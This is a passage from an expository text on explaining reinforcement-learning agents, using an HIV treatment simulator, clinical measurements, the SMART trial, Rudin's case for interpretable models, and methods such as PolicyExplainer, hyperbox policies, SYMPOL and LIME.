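Adams and colleagues found their drug schedules by running the equations forward. They tried all 4,096 ways of switching the two drugs on and off in five-day blocks over 30 days, kept the best, and moved on to the next 30 days. Ernst and colleagues wanted a method that would work from patients' records alone, without the equations.

They used an algorithm called fitted Q iteration. Its data are transitions, each consisting of a patient's six values, the drugs given, and the six values five days later. The first estimate of the Q-value is just the immediate reward. Each later estimate adds the best value available from the next state:

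$$\hat{Q}_k(s,a) \approx R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{k-1}(s',a') .$$

In each round, an ensemble of 50 regression trees learns to predict the right-hand side from the six features and the two drug settings. After 400 rounds, the agent's policy is to choose the action with the highest estimated value.

The training data came from simulated patients, all starting in the unhealthy state. The first 30 received random drugs for 1,000 days, which gave 6,000 transitions. The next 30 received random drugs 15% of the time and otherwise followed the policy learned so far. After ten rounds, the researchers had 60,000 transitions from 300 patients.

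Under the final policy, a patient received treatment for about 380 days, with some breaks, and then stopped both drugs permanently. By then the patient was on course for the healthy state. A policy learned from only ten patients scored better over the long run than giving both drugs forever or never giving any.

The equations help explain why treatment lasted about a year. The number of cytotoxic cells can grow by at most about 3% a day, so going from 24 to 353,108 takes at least 280 days, even if the number of infected cells stays at its ideal level throughout. An explanation could describe this in the agent's own features as keeping the number of infected cells moderate until the immune response is strong, then stopping treatment. That would be clear, and correct for the simulated patient.

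### Variables chosen by modellers

Adams, Banks and colleagues chose the six features to model HIV infection, not because doctors would find them useful in an explanation. *HIV dynamics* (2005), a companion paper, gives the reasons for each. A basic model needs virus, uninfected cells and infected cells. The researchers added the immune response because it seemed crucial to treatment interruption. They used two types of target cell partly because this keeps a low level of virus in the model during treatment, as happens in real patients. They left out chronically infected cells to keep the model simple.

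The 2005 team included a physician from Massachusetts General Hospital and wanted variables they could compare with patient data. But their aim was to fit a model and test schedules, not to find out how doctors describe a patient.

In 2004, Adams and colleagues wrote that the model's two cell types were "potentially" lymphocytes and macrophages, and in 2005 they wrote "perhaps". Ernst and colleagues and later papers dropped the qualification. An explanation that mentions infected macrophages therefore sounds more like a biological measurement than the original model justifies.

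The healthy state also depends on a modelling choice. The constant $K_d$ controls how many infected cells it takes to impair the immune response, and the authors changed it by a factor of 100 to show that the model could have more than one stable state. They mark four of their 22 listed constants as estimates from human data and two as estimates from macaques. Ernst and colleagues describe the model as validated on real clinical data, but the 2005 paper says its authors do not claim to have a good model of HIV progression and treatment.

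Researchers who explain agents then adopted these variables. Mishra and colleagues, for example, chose test problems, including an HIV one, whose states already had features people could understand.

An algorithm could also choose the features. Fonteneau, Wehenkel and Ernst propose one in *Variable selection for dynamic treatment regimes*, arguing that doctors may prefer treatment rules that use only a few indicators. Their method scores each indicator by how much it helps the regression trees predict Q-values, keeps the best few and retrains the agent. When they added up to three noise variables to a toy problem about driving a car up a hill, the method ranked the car's position and speed above the noise. They did not test it on patients. The method would favour whatever predicts the reward, so in the HIV simulator it might well keep the immune response, whether or not a clinic can measure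 it.

### What a clinic can measure

Only one of the six features, viral load, appears as a separate measurement on a routine laboratory report. A 2013 copy of AIDSinfo's *Guidelines for the Use of Antiretroviral Agents in HIV-1-Infected Adults and Adolescents* lists two markers in routine use, the CD4 count and the viral load. The current US guideline *Laboratory Testing* describes the CD4 count as the most important laboratory indicator of immune function.

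| Simulator's feature | In routine care |
|---|---|
| Free virus | Measured, as viral load |
| Uninfected CD4+ T-lymphocytes | Only as part of the total CD4 count |
| Infected CD4+ T-lymphocytes | Only as part of the total CD4 count |
| Uninfected macrophages | Not measured |
| Infected macrophages | Not measured |
| Immune response | Not a routine marker, though some research data include it |

Ernst and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that the technology of the time could not separate healthy from infected lymphocytes and macrophages in real patients. The clinical data available to Adams and colleagues in 2005 typically consisted of the total CD4 count, the viral load and the immune response.

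A doctor could use the total CD4 count as a rough guide to the uninfected cells, because infected cells make up about 7% of it in the unhealthy state. The total is a poor guide to the infected cells, since a fall from 11,945 to 76 per millilitre would change the count by only 12 per microlitre but greatly improve the patient's outlook in the model. The immune response is the most problematic feature, because it supplies nearly all of the reward and doctors do not routinely measure it.

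The timing is unrealistic as well. The simulator gives the agent a full set of readings every five days, or 73 times a year. The US *Laboratory Testing Schedule Before and After Antiretroviral Therapy Initiation* sets a viral load test four to eight weeks after a patient starts or changes treatment, and a CD4 count three months after starting. By the time of that viral load test, the agent would already have made five to eleven further decisions.

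### What the six features leave out

The simulator lacks some information that a doctor would want about a patient who is not responding to treatment. *Laboratory Testing* recommends that clinicians check whether the patient is taking the drugs, whether enough of each drug is reaching the body, and whether other medicines are interfering. It also recommends a drug resistance test to help choose the next treatment.

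The simulator has only one kind of virus, which never becomes resistant, and every simulated patient takes every prescribed dose. It therefore leaves out missed doses and resistance, two of the main dangers of a complicated schedule for real patients. Adams and colleagues discuss side effects, missed doses and resistance in their introduction as reasons to look for better schedules, but their model has no variable for any of the three.

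The features also don't include the patient's history. If a patient has taken a reverse transcriptase inhibitor for years and carries virus resistant to it, the true value of $\epsilon_1$ may be close to 0 instead of 0.7. The agent would still treat that patient like any other with the same six readings.

Research on real patients uses a very different list of features. *Combining Kernel and Model Based Learning for HIV Therapy Selection* (Parbhoo, Bogojeska and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 32,960 people in EuResist, a large database of HIV treatment. The features were viral load, CD4 count, 70 resistance mutations, age, gender, risk group and treatment history. The agent chose among 312 combinations of 20 drugs, compared with four actions in the simulator. One of the paper's models made decisions every six months instead of every five days.

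The reward used quantities that appear in the records. With $V$ for viral load, $T$ for CD4 count and $|M|$ for the number of resistance mutations, it was

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.7\log V + 0.6\log T - 0.2\,|M| & \text{if the virus is detectable,}\\ 5 + 0.6\log T - 0.2\,|M| & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

Treatment history mattered a great deal. One method matched patients who had taken similar drugs in a similar order and were likely to have similar resistance. The researchers trained one version to pick drugs that would work immediately and another to maximise long-run reward. On 3,000 patients kept out of training, they estimated a five-year reward of 2.17 for the first version and 9.48 for the second. A drug that lowers the viral load today can leave resistant virus that limits later choices. The best result, 11.47, came from combining the long-run version with another model, which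 the system tended to use for patients with long histories.

These figures are estimates from past records, and no patient received treatment from the agent. The features leave out side effects and whether patients took their drugs, but an HIV doctor could find most of the features in a patient's file. The study also cites a common definition of successful therapy as a viral load below 400 copies, and the simulator's "healthy" patient is slightly above that.

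### Same readings, different patients

The agent never sees the equations' constants, which describe how quickly a simulated patient's cells grow, die and become infected. Even perfect measurements of all six features would therefore not fully describe the patient.

Adams and colleagues raised $b_E$, the maximum birth rate of cytotoxic cells, from 0.3 to 0.4 and changed nothing else. The unhealthy stable state disappeared, leaving only the one in which the immune system controls the virus without treatment.

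Suppose two untreated patients have exactly the readings in the "unhealthy" column, but each has a different one of the two values of $b_E$. In the equations, the first patient's immune response stays at 24, while the second's rises to about 38 within five days and keeps rising. The first patient needs treatment to recover, but the second would eventually control the virus without it. An explanation based only on the six current readings could not be used to distinguish the two patients, although a second blood test could.

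Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, built a method for this situation. They treated 22 constants as hidden parameters, including the efficacies of the two drug classes, and varied them at random to create different patients. Small changes in these constants could alter a patient's behaviour enough to require a different policy.

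The method trained a neural network to predict a patient's next readings from the six features, the chosen drugs and five extra numbers that summarise how that patient differs from others. The network first learned from five simulated patients. For a new patient, the program estimated the five numbers from one episode of treatment and then learned a good policy. A single model that averaged over patients did worse.

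One episode in this simulator lasts 1,000 days, so adapting to a new patient "after a single episode" requires nearly three years of blood tests every five days. The five extra numbers also have no medical names. If an agent used them to choose drugs, its explanation to a doctor would again contain unlabelled entries, and leaving them out would hide part of the reason for the choice.

Ernst and colleagues suggested adding facts that doctors already record, such as general medical condition, the type of HIV and the presence of resistant strains. These facts would be easier to explain, but they may not capture everything that makes patients respond differently.

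### What happened to treatment interruption

When Adams and colleagues built their model, planned interruption of treatment looked promising. One man, known as the Berlin patient, had stopped treatment twice and then controlled the virus after stopping for good. In one small study, five of eight patients stayed off treatment for five to nine months with fewer than 500 copies of the virus. Other patients did badly, and researchers had not agreed on a schedule for the interruptions.

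El-Sadr, Lundgren and colleagues tested one version of the idea in the SMART trial, reported in *CD4+ Count-Guided Interruption of Antiretroviral Treatment* (2006), which came out the same year as Ernst and colleagues' paper. They randomly assigned 5,472 people with CD4 counts above 350 to two groups. One group took their drugs continuously. The other stopped until their CD4 count fell below 250, took drugs until it rose above 350, and then stopped again.

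Over an average of 16 months, 120 people in the interruption group and 47 in the continuous group died or developed an opportunistic disease (an infection or cancer that occurs mainly in people with weak immune systems). The hazard ratio was 2.6, meaning that the risk at any given time was 2.6 times as high with interruptions. The risk of death alone was 1.8 times as high. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that the investigators stopped the trial early because of these results.

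Major heart, kidney and liver disease was 1.7 times as common in the interruption group, even though these patients took only about a third as much medication and interruption was meant to spare them the harm that drugs cause. Of the 40 deaths with a known cause in that group, only four were from opportunistic disease, while 11 were from cancers unrelated to HIV and seven from cardiovascular events. None of the simulator's six features would record a tumour or a heart attack.

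The familiar features explained part of the harm. When El-Sadr and colleagues adjusted for each person's latest CD4 count and viral load, the hazard ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.5. The confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 2.1, so it is unclear how much of the risk those two measurements leave unexplained.

SMART tested a different interruption rule from the agent's. That rule used only the CD4 count, and most participants already had their virus under control. The agent uses six readings, reviews treatment every five days and tries to build up an immune response before stopping treatment for good. The trial therefore can't show that the agent's schedule would fail, but it shows how dangerous a reasonable-looking interruption rule can be in real people.

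The six features also leave out the amount of viral DNA hidden inside cells, including resting lymphocytes. In a different simulation, *HIV Reservoirs and Immune Surveillance Evasion Cause the Failure of Structured Treatment Interruptions* (Mancini, Castiglione and colleagues, 2012) followed 250 patients over 48 weeks of treatment and then gave each a bacterial infection. Three schedules from clinical trials led to between 1.95 and 3.52 times as many deaths as continuous treatment, even though the simulated virus could not become resistant. Alternating four weeks on and four weeks off was the worst. It left patients with CD4 counts similar to those from alternating single weeks, but the two schedules differed in the amount of hidden viral DNA.

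That study also found a schedule, mostly two weeks on and one week off, that used 40% less medication and kept 90% of patients alive, compared with 91.5% on continuous treatment. Simulations therefore still suggest that some interruption schedule might work, but doctors do not treat this as a reason to try one in ordinary care. The US guideline *Interruption of Antiretroviral Therapy* recommends against stopping treatment outside a clinical trial, and warns of viral rebound, disease progression and a higher risk of passing HIV to others. The simulator's reward does not include the risk of transmission. Another US guideline, *Management of Children Receiving Antiretroviral Therapy*, notes that randomised trials in adults found more illness and death with planned interruptions.

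Researchers still run carefully monitored treatment interruptions to test possible cures. Treatment Action Group's *Community recommendations for clinical research involving antiretroviral treatment interruptions* describes plans for a large study to find biological markers that predict who will control the virus after stopping treatment. A doctor would need such a marker to use the agent's advice safely, and the simulator provides its immune response feature as if that marker were already known.

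Suppose the trained agent recommends stopping both drugs because the immune response is strong and few cells are infected. An HIV doctor could object that no routine test provides either value, that a viral load of 415 copies is not viral suppression, and that guidelines advise against stopping. The doctor could not raise these objections if the explanation used six unlabelled numbers. The objections depend on medical knowledge that the explanation does not contain, so a reader without that knowledge could find the recommendation reasonable, even though the explanation accurately describes why the agent made it.

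## The view that agent and expert should share one set of features

The doctor could challenge the HIV agent's advice because the explanation used the same readings that the agent had used. Some researchers want every agent that makes high-stakes decisions to work this way. If $\phi$ is the map from states to the expert's features, the agent receives $\phi(s)$ and nothing else:

$$\pi(s) = h(\phi(s)).$$

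Here $h$ is whatever the agent has learned, from a short list of rules to a large neural network. Because the agent and the expert use the same features, nobody has to translate between vocabularies. Sharing features also prevents aliasing, in which two states that the agent treats differently have the same description in the explanation vocabulary. For example, two patients with the same feature vector must get the same drugs. Aliasing can return, however, if an explanation rounds or bins the feature values.

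### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) makes the general case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. People often explain one with a surrogate model that copies it. Rudin argues that such an explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. A copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a false account of one decision in ten, and the user doesn't know which ones.

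Even a high-fidelity copy may use different features from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret scoring system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, the simple model could predict the scores well and still be a wrong explanation of them.

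Two of Rudin's other points apply to doctors. Experts often know things that aren't in the data, and they can only take these into account if they can see which information the model already uses. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Mistakes in the inputs are also easier to catch when a model uses a few familiar features. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, so if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all forms will have at least one.

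Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models perform worse, calling it a myth for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict power failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more from understanding the results and correcting the data. Three rules about age, sex and previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on records from one Florida county. Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and more of the experts' time to build.

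The claim that an explanation "must be wrong" is too strong when it explains a single decision. The earlier rule for heading south to a passenger at Yellow holds in every taxi state it covers, even though it leaves out most of the policy. Rudin's evidence also comes from models that make one prediction at a time, while an agent's small errors can add up over hundreds of steps. Rudin also requires $h$ to be readable, which shared features alone don't guarantee.

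### How PolicyExplainer answers a question

PolicyExplainer, a program that lets users question an agent, uses the same features for the agent and the user. Mishra and colleagues assume that a state is a feature vector and that the expert understands every feature in it, which was already true of their test problems. They consider this assumption a simplification and plan to relax it in future work.

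Their HIV agent is a neural network that takes the patient's six readings and estimates a Q-value for each of the four drug options. The readings can take infinitely many values, so the program can't list every state as it does for the taxi. Mishra and colleagues kept the 568 most important states that the agent encountered, scoring importance with a function from HIGHLIGHTS. They then trained a surrogate decision tree on these states.

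To turn a path through the tree into a rule, the program starts with the full range of every feature and narrows a feature's range each time the path tests it. If a path tests the same feature twice, the rule keeps the overlap of the two ranges. Features that the path never tests don't appear in the rule.

The following example uses invented numbers, which come from no trained agent. Suppose part of the tree looks like this:

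```
Immune response below 20,000?
  yes: (rest of the tree)
  no:  Free virus below 3,000?
         yes: Immune response below 100,000?
                yes: protease inhibitor only
                no:  no drugs
         no:  Free virus below 10,000?
                yes: Infected CD4+ cells below 300?
                       yes: protease inhibitor only
                       no:  both drugs
                no:  both drugs
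```

A doctor is looking at a patient for whom the agent recommends no drugs. States A and B are two of the 568 states in which the agent gives both drugs. The patient's state has the same macrophage counts as A and B.

| Per millilitre | Patient | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected CD4+ cells | 700,000 | 690,000 | 660,000 |
| Infected CD4+ cells | 150 | 3,700 | 750 |
| Free virus | 800 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
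| Immune response | 150,000 | 145,000 | 140,000 |
| Agent's action | No drugs | Both drugs | Both drugs |

To answer "Why no drugs?", the program follows the patient's own path. On that path, the immune response is at least 20,000, free virus is below 3,000, and the immune response is at least 100,000. The third condition implies the first, so the answer is "no drugs, because the immune response is at least 100,000 and free virus is below 3,000".

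**Why not both drugs?** "Both drugs" is the foil. The program looks for the nearest state in which the agent chooses the foil, measuring nearness by the Euclidean distance between feature vectors:

$$d(s,s') = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (f_i - f'_i)^2}.$$

State A is about 22,500 away and state B about 41,400, so the program picks A. It shows A's rule next to the patient's: the agent gives both drugs when the immune response is at least 20,000 and free virus is at least 10,000.

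To explain when the agent gives both drugs, the program finds every leaf (end point of the tree) with that action and counts the states that reach it. Suppose five such leaves cover 140, 90, 45, 12 and 3 states. The program shows the rules for the first three, which account for 275 of the 290 states.

Answers like these can expose behaviour that anyone who knows the job would find odd. In another test problem, a robot can carry two boxes but only carries one. An imagined user asks why it doesn't pick up the second, and learns that it only picks up a box when its hands are empty. However, this rule doesn't explain why the robot learned the habit, and the Q-values show only a slight loss from picking up the second box.

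### Where these answers can go wrong

The "why not" answer above is poor. State A has about 25 times the patient's amounts of virus and infected cells, while B has only five times those amounts. The program still ranks A above B because B has 40,000 fewer uninfected CD4+ cells than the patient, and this difference of about 6% outweighs all the others.

Plain Euclidean distance gives more weight to features with large values. Between the simulator's unhealthy and healthy states, uninfected CD4+ cells differ by about 800,000 and uninfected macrophages by about 600, so the macrophages hardly count. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, avoided this problem by scaling every feature to between 0 and 1 before measuring distances between the states of a walking robot. If the four features in the table range from 0 to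 maximums of 1,000,000, 12,000, 64,000 and 360,000, the scaled distance is 0.42 to A and 0.09 to B. The program would choose B, and the doctor would learn that the agent can switch to both drugs at 3,000 copies of the virus instead of 10,000. That could affect how soon the doctor orders another test.

The reported fidelity of at least 99% is also less informative for HIV than for the taxi. Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted their trees. This does no harm for the taxi, because the training data include all 500 states, but the 568 HIV states are only a sample. A new patient will almost never match one of them exactly, and the paper doesn't report how often the tree and the agent agree on other states. A simple test would be to run the agent on new simulated patients and compare its choices with the tree's.

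The sampling also affects the "when" answers. Mishra and colleagues chose states by importance rather than by how often patients are in them, so the leaf with the most states may not describe the agent's most common reason for giving a drug.

The most basic problem is that the agent is still a neural network, which may use the six readings differently from the tree, even though both receive the same ones. In the simulator, an untreated patient settles at a little over five copies of free virus for every infected cell, so a tree that splits on free virus could match a network that relies on infected cells. ProPublica's model could likewise match COMPAS without using the same features. The tree and the network could also disagree during treatment, because a protease inhibitor lowers the ratio to about 3.7. Ten students found PolicyExplainer's answers easier to understand than a text version,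 but ease of understanding can't show which reading the network relies on.

Rudin would question keeping the network if a tree copies it so well. Mishra and colleagues don't report how well patients would do if the tree chose the drugs.

### A policy made of boxes

Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, make the policy itself readable. A hyperbox is a set of ranges, one for each feature, and a patient is inside it if every value falls within its range. The policy gives one treatment to patients inside any of its boxes and the other treatment to everyone else:

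$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \text{treatment 1} & \text{if } x \in B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_M,\\ \text{treatment 2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Tschernutter and colleagues tested the method on ACTG 175, a randomised trial from the 1990s that compared four treatments for HIV. They used the 1,056 patients who received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with a second drug, zalcitabine. The public file has 2,139 patients. *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (2026) points out that the original trial reported 2,467, and that an earlier description of the file doesn't give the complete rule for leaving out the rest.

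The policy could use 12 features. Five were numbers: age, weight, CD4 count, CD8 count (another group of immune cells) and the Karnofsky score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a patient manages daily life. The other seven had two possible values each: gender, race, homosexual activity, injected drug use, symptoms, earlier HIV treatment and haemophilia. All 12 could be in a patient's file, unlike the simulator's infected macrophages. The goal was the largest rise in CD4 count after 20 weeks. The policy makes only one decision per patient, so the problem is much simpler than choosing drugs every five days.

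Each patient in the trial received only one treatment, so the researchers had to estimate what the other would have done. They combined a model of the outcomes with a model of who received which treatment. The result is a weight $\psi_i$, which is positive if patient $i$ seems to have received the better option. The search then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i \,\mathbb{1}[T_i \neq \pi(x_i)],$$

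where $T_i$ is the treatment that the patient received. The policy pays a penalty for disagreeing with a good choice and gains from disagreeing with a bad one.

There can be up to $2^n$ boxes to consider. The algorithm starts with a few, finds the best combination, looks for a new box that would improve it, and repeats. An expert can either limit the number of boxes directly or state how large a loss in the average CD4 count would be acceptable in exchange for one fewer rule.

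With a limit of five boxes, the policy recommended zidovudine with zalcitabine for anyone who fits a row of this table, and zidovudine alone for everyone else:

| Age | Weight (kg) | CD4 count | Karnofsky | CD8 count | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–62 | 47.8–87.09 | 122–411 | 90–100 | 116–2,130 | None |
| 25–54 | 49.44–111.13 | 437–771 | 80–100 | 1,059–2,739 | No drug abuse, no haemophilia |
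| 23–40 | 52.39–83.0 | 450–630 | 90–100 | 370–978 | None |
| 17–43 | 92.7–149.0 | 143–770 | 80–100 | 418–3,190 | None |
| 31–66 | 81.8–89.81 | 415–663 | 90–100 | 752–2,248 | No drug abuse |

This table is the entire policy, so its fidelity is 100% by definition. On the trial data, it scored −0.0540 (lower is better), compared with −0.0349 for a decision tree and −0.0340 for a neural network. The search minimises this same score, so the result may partly reflect a close fit to these patients. In simulations where the researchers knew the best policy, a table with enough boxes did about as well as a neural network.

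### Reading the boxes critically

Because this policy is readable, a doctor can find its faults. For example, a 45-year-old with a CD4 count of 300, a CD8 count of 900 and a Karnofsky score of 90 fits the first row at 87.0 kg and gets both drugs, but at 87.5 kg fits no row and gets zidovudine alone. No doctor would change a prescription over half a kilogram. The limit of 87.09 kg has no medical meaning, because the search places the edges of boxes at the values of patients in the data.

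The default is also questionable. Everyone over 66 and everyone with a Karnofsky score below 80 gets zidovudine alone, yet *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) notes that combination therapy slowed the disease on average. With survival time as the goal, *Counterfactual Survival Q-learning via Buckley-James Boosting* (2025) learned two treatment rules from the same trial, which recommended combination therapy for 2,051 and 2,110 of the 2,139 patients. The different goal may explain some of the disagreement, but a doctor should want to know why the sickest patients get the weaker treatment. Readers may well miss such problems, since nine of ten practitioners who saw the boxes said they would consider using the recommendations.

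A bigger worry is that the patterns may be noise. Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026), in *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, report that standard tests on ACTG 175 show no sign that patients' characteristics change the effect of treatment. Competing tree methods found several subgroups, but theirs found none. *Unsupervised dense random survival forests identify interpretable patient profiles* (2026) compared zidovudine plus didanosine with didanosine alone. It reshuffled the treatment labels 10,000 times to see what chance would produce, and found no significant differences between patients in how much they benefited. These results are a reason to doubt the policy, but they don't refute it, because the studies don't all compare the same drugs as the boxes do.

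A rule built from familiar features can look convincing even when it fits noise. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* built a tree of subgroups from the same trial and cited as support that the tree's features are known to influence how HIV progresses. But a feature can predict who will get sicker without predicting which drug works better for them. For example, a low CD4 count could mean a worse prognosis on either treatment. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) sensibly recommends testing whether treatment effects differ between patients, and learning a rule only if they do.

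The method also has practical limits. Tschernutter and colleagues restrict it to about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 features. They calculate that the boxes can be more compact than a decision tree, which might need a depth of 120 to express five boxes over 12 features. But they guarantee a close match to the best policy only with enough data and enough boxes, and a doctor can't understand a policy with 200 boxes.

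### Trees that choose the actions

Other researchers let a decision tree act as the agent over many steps. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained trees by trial and error with a method called SYMPOL. They compared these with neural networks and with trees that copied a network and then acted in its place. Higher scores are better:

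| Task | Neural network | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0.760 | 0.953 | 0.799 |

The copied trees did worse than the directly trained ones on all four tasks, even though they had about 290 nodes on average compared with about 50. This is a reason not to assume that PolicyExplainer's tree could replace the HIV agent. Rudin's claim that readable models need not perform worse holds for the pole and the lava grid but not for the spacecraft, even though the spacecraft's state consists of meaningful quantities such as position and speed. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit problems with distinct categories better than problems in physics. Davoodi and Komeili consider worse performance the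 main limitation of readable policies, and add that making the policies more complex to compensate makes them harder to read.

The same study has the clearest example of a person catching an error by reading a policy. An agent had to cross a grid and reach a goal while avoiding lava, and during training the goal was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task every time, but when the researchers read it, they saw that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. The neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have predicted this from their weights. The researchers then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random places, and it solved the altered grids.

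More recent work tries to keep such trees small and to measure how readable they are. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) turns neural networks into trees and then cuts branches. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring interpretability by how much time and memory a policy needs, because user studies are expensive. These measures don't depend on what the features are called, so a tree that splits on x12 would score the same as one that splits on viral load.

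### Readable policies from patients' records

Doctors can't let an agent experiment on patients, so a medical policy usually has to come from past records. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) fits decision trees to doctors' choices for 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. Each leaf groups patients whom doctors treat alike, and the simplest policy recommends the most common treatment in the leaf. For arthritis, the paper uses one tree to predict whether a patient will switch treatment and another to predict the new treatment, because a single tree repeated the same conditions in several branches.

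They estimated that this policy would do somewhat better than current practice in both diseases. More importantly, the estimates were based on more data. To judge a new policy from old records, researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy recommends. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients who contribute to the estimate. For arthritis, it was 406 for the tree policy and between 3 and 7 for four reinforcement learning policies. In the sepsis data, choosing treatments at random got the best estimate, but that estimate is worthless because its effective sample size was only 1.6.

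This advantage comes from staying close to what doctors already do, not from readability, since an unreadable model of the same habits would have it too. The readable tree also lets doctors check whether the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the result. Matsson and colleagues admit that such omissions could bias their estimates, and that the data might support better policies than theirs.

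In *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Langevin (2026) developed a rule for choosing among four treatment options, including no treatment, for people with both HIV and hepatitis C. The method groups patients using all the available features and estimates how well each option works in each group. A decision tree then assigns new patients to a group using only a few features that a doctor can obtain. Langevin notes that the simpler this tree is, the more patients it puts in the wrong group. The method also accounts for patients who don't complete their treatment, which the HIV simulator leaves out.

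Langevin's rule shows how hard it can be to use one set of features throughout. The doctor can read the tree, but the groups it predicts come from a longer list of features, so the doctor still can't see part of the reason for a recommendation. Using the tree's shorter list for both would solve this, but might make the groups less accurate.

All these policies started from features that someone had already named. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* identifies this as a limitation of earlier tree methods, which needed either structured inputs or handmade features. An agent that works from camera images or medical scans has no list of named features, so someone would have to write one before training, and the agent could never act on anything missing from that list.

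## The view that the agent should keep its own representation and translate

Instead of giving an agent the expert's features, researchers can let it compute with whatever works best and translate its decisions afterwards. If $\rho(s)$ is the agent's representation of a state, the policy is

$$\pi(s) = h(\rho(s)),$$

and only the explanation uses the expert's features, $\phi(s)$. An agent could read a medical scan as millions of pixel values, for example, while its explanations mention the size of a tumour.

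One argument for this arrangement is performance. In the tests by Marton and colleagues, a neural network landed the spacecraft far better than a readable tree did, and few people would choose a worse agent because its rules were easier to follow. A second argument is flexibility. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a method that treats the model as a black box will also work on future models, and that it lets people compare very different models in the same terms. The agent also doesn't need retraining when the vocabulary changes to suit a different listener.

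Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) hold in *Bridging the Gap* that the "onus" of explaining an AI system's decisions in the user's own vocabulary falls on the system. They take no position on how the system should reach those decisions. Even an agent that already computes with symbols has this duty, because the user may not know its symbols.

Rudin's objection applies here, since a translation can misstate what the agent did. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, reply that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People explain their pets' behaviour with rough mental models that still help them plan. That standard is reasonable for guessing which room a robot will enter next, but a doctor deciding whether to stop a patient's drugs needs a more faithful explanation.

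### Describing when an agent acts

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) describes a system meant to let robots answer questions from the people who work beside them. Hayes and Shah note that even a co-worker who can read a robot's control code may learn little from it. Their system works with hand-written controllers and ones that use reinforcement learning, including neural networks.

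The system describes each state with predicates such as "the passenger is in the taxi", which a program or classifier marks as true or false. The controller doesn't need them. If someone asks when the robot takes a certain action, the system collects the states in which the robot takes it, writes each as a combination of predicates, and simplifies the result with logic.

For the taxi, let $P$ mean that the passenger is aboard, $D$ that the taxi is at the destination, and $W$ that there is a wall beside the taxi. The agent drops the passenger off in some states where all three are true and in others where only $P$ and $D$ are. The two descriptions differ only in $W$, so the wall can't matter:

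$$(P \wedge D \wedge W) \vee (P \wedge D \wedge \neg W) = P \wedge D .$$

The system can use a sentence template to express the result as "the taxi drops the passenger off when the passenger is aboard and the taxi is at the destination." Without the predicate $D$, no formula would be correct, because the agent drops the passenger off in some states where $P$ is true and keeps driving in others.

PolicyExplainer could work similarly. Mishra and colleagues say the program doesn't require its tree and the agent to share features, so the tree could learn from $\phi(s)$ while the agent used a different representation. They left out games with image input because learning readable features from pixels was still an open problem.

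### How LIME separates the two representations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built this separation into LIME, which alters an input slightly and fits a linear model to the effects. They write $x$ for the model's input and $x'$ for an interpretable version, a list of zeros and ones. A text classifier may compute with embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words, while $x'$ records only which words are present. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel, while $x'$ records which patches of similar neighbouring pixels are visible. LIME switches off some entries of $x'$, rebuilds a full input to match (by greying out patches, for example), and runs the original model on it, so the model always gets inputs in its own format and the person sees only words or patches. The choice of $x'$ limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model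 that labels sepia photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can express the reason for the label.

Patches are also poorly suited to explaining an agent's decisions. Highlighting an enemy doesn't show the viewer that the problem is the enemy's position to the left of the player. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore replaced machine-made patches with concepts that users name.

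### Explaining why the user's plan fails

In their method, the user proposes a whole alternative plan as the foil. The program must show that the foil either fails or costs more than the agent's plan. If the foil is just as good or better, the agent could switch to it.

Their main example comes from a modified version of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. The agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and go on to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks about two alternatives, moving left without jumping and attacking the skull. The researchers added the attack action to the game for illustration.

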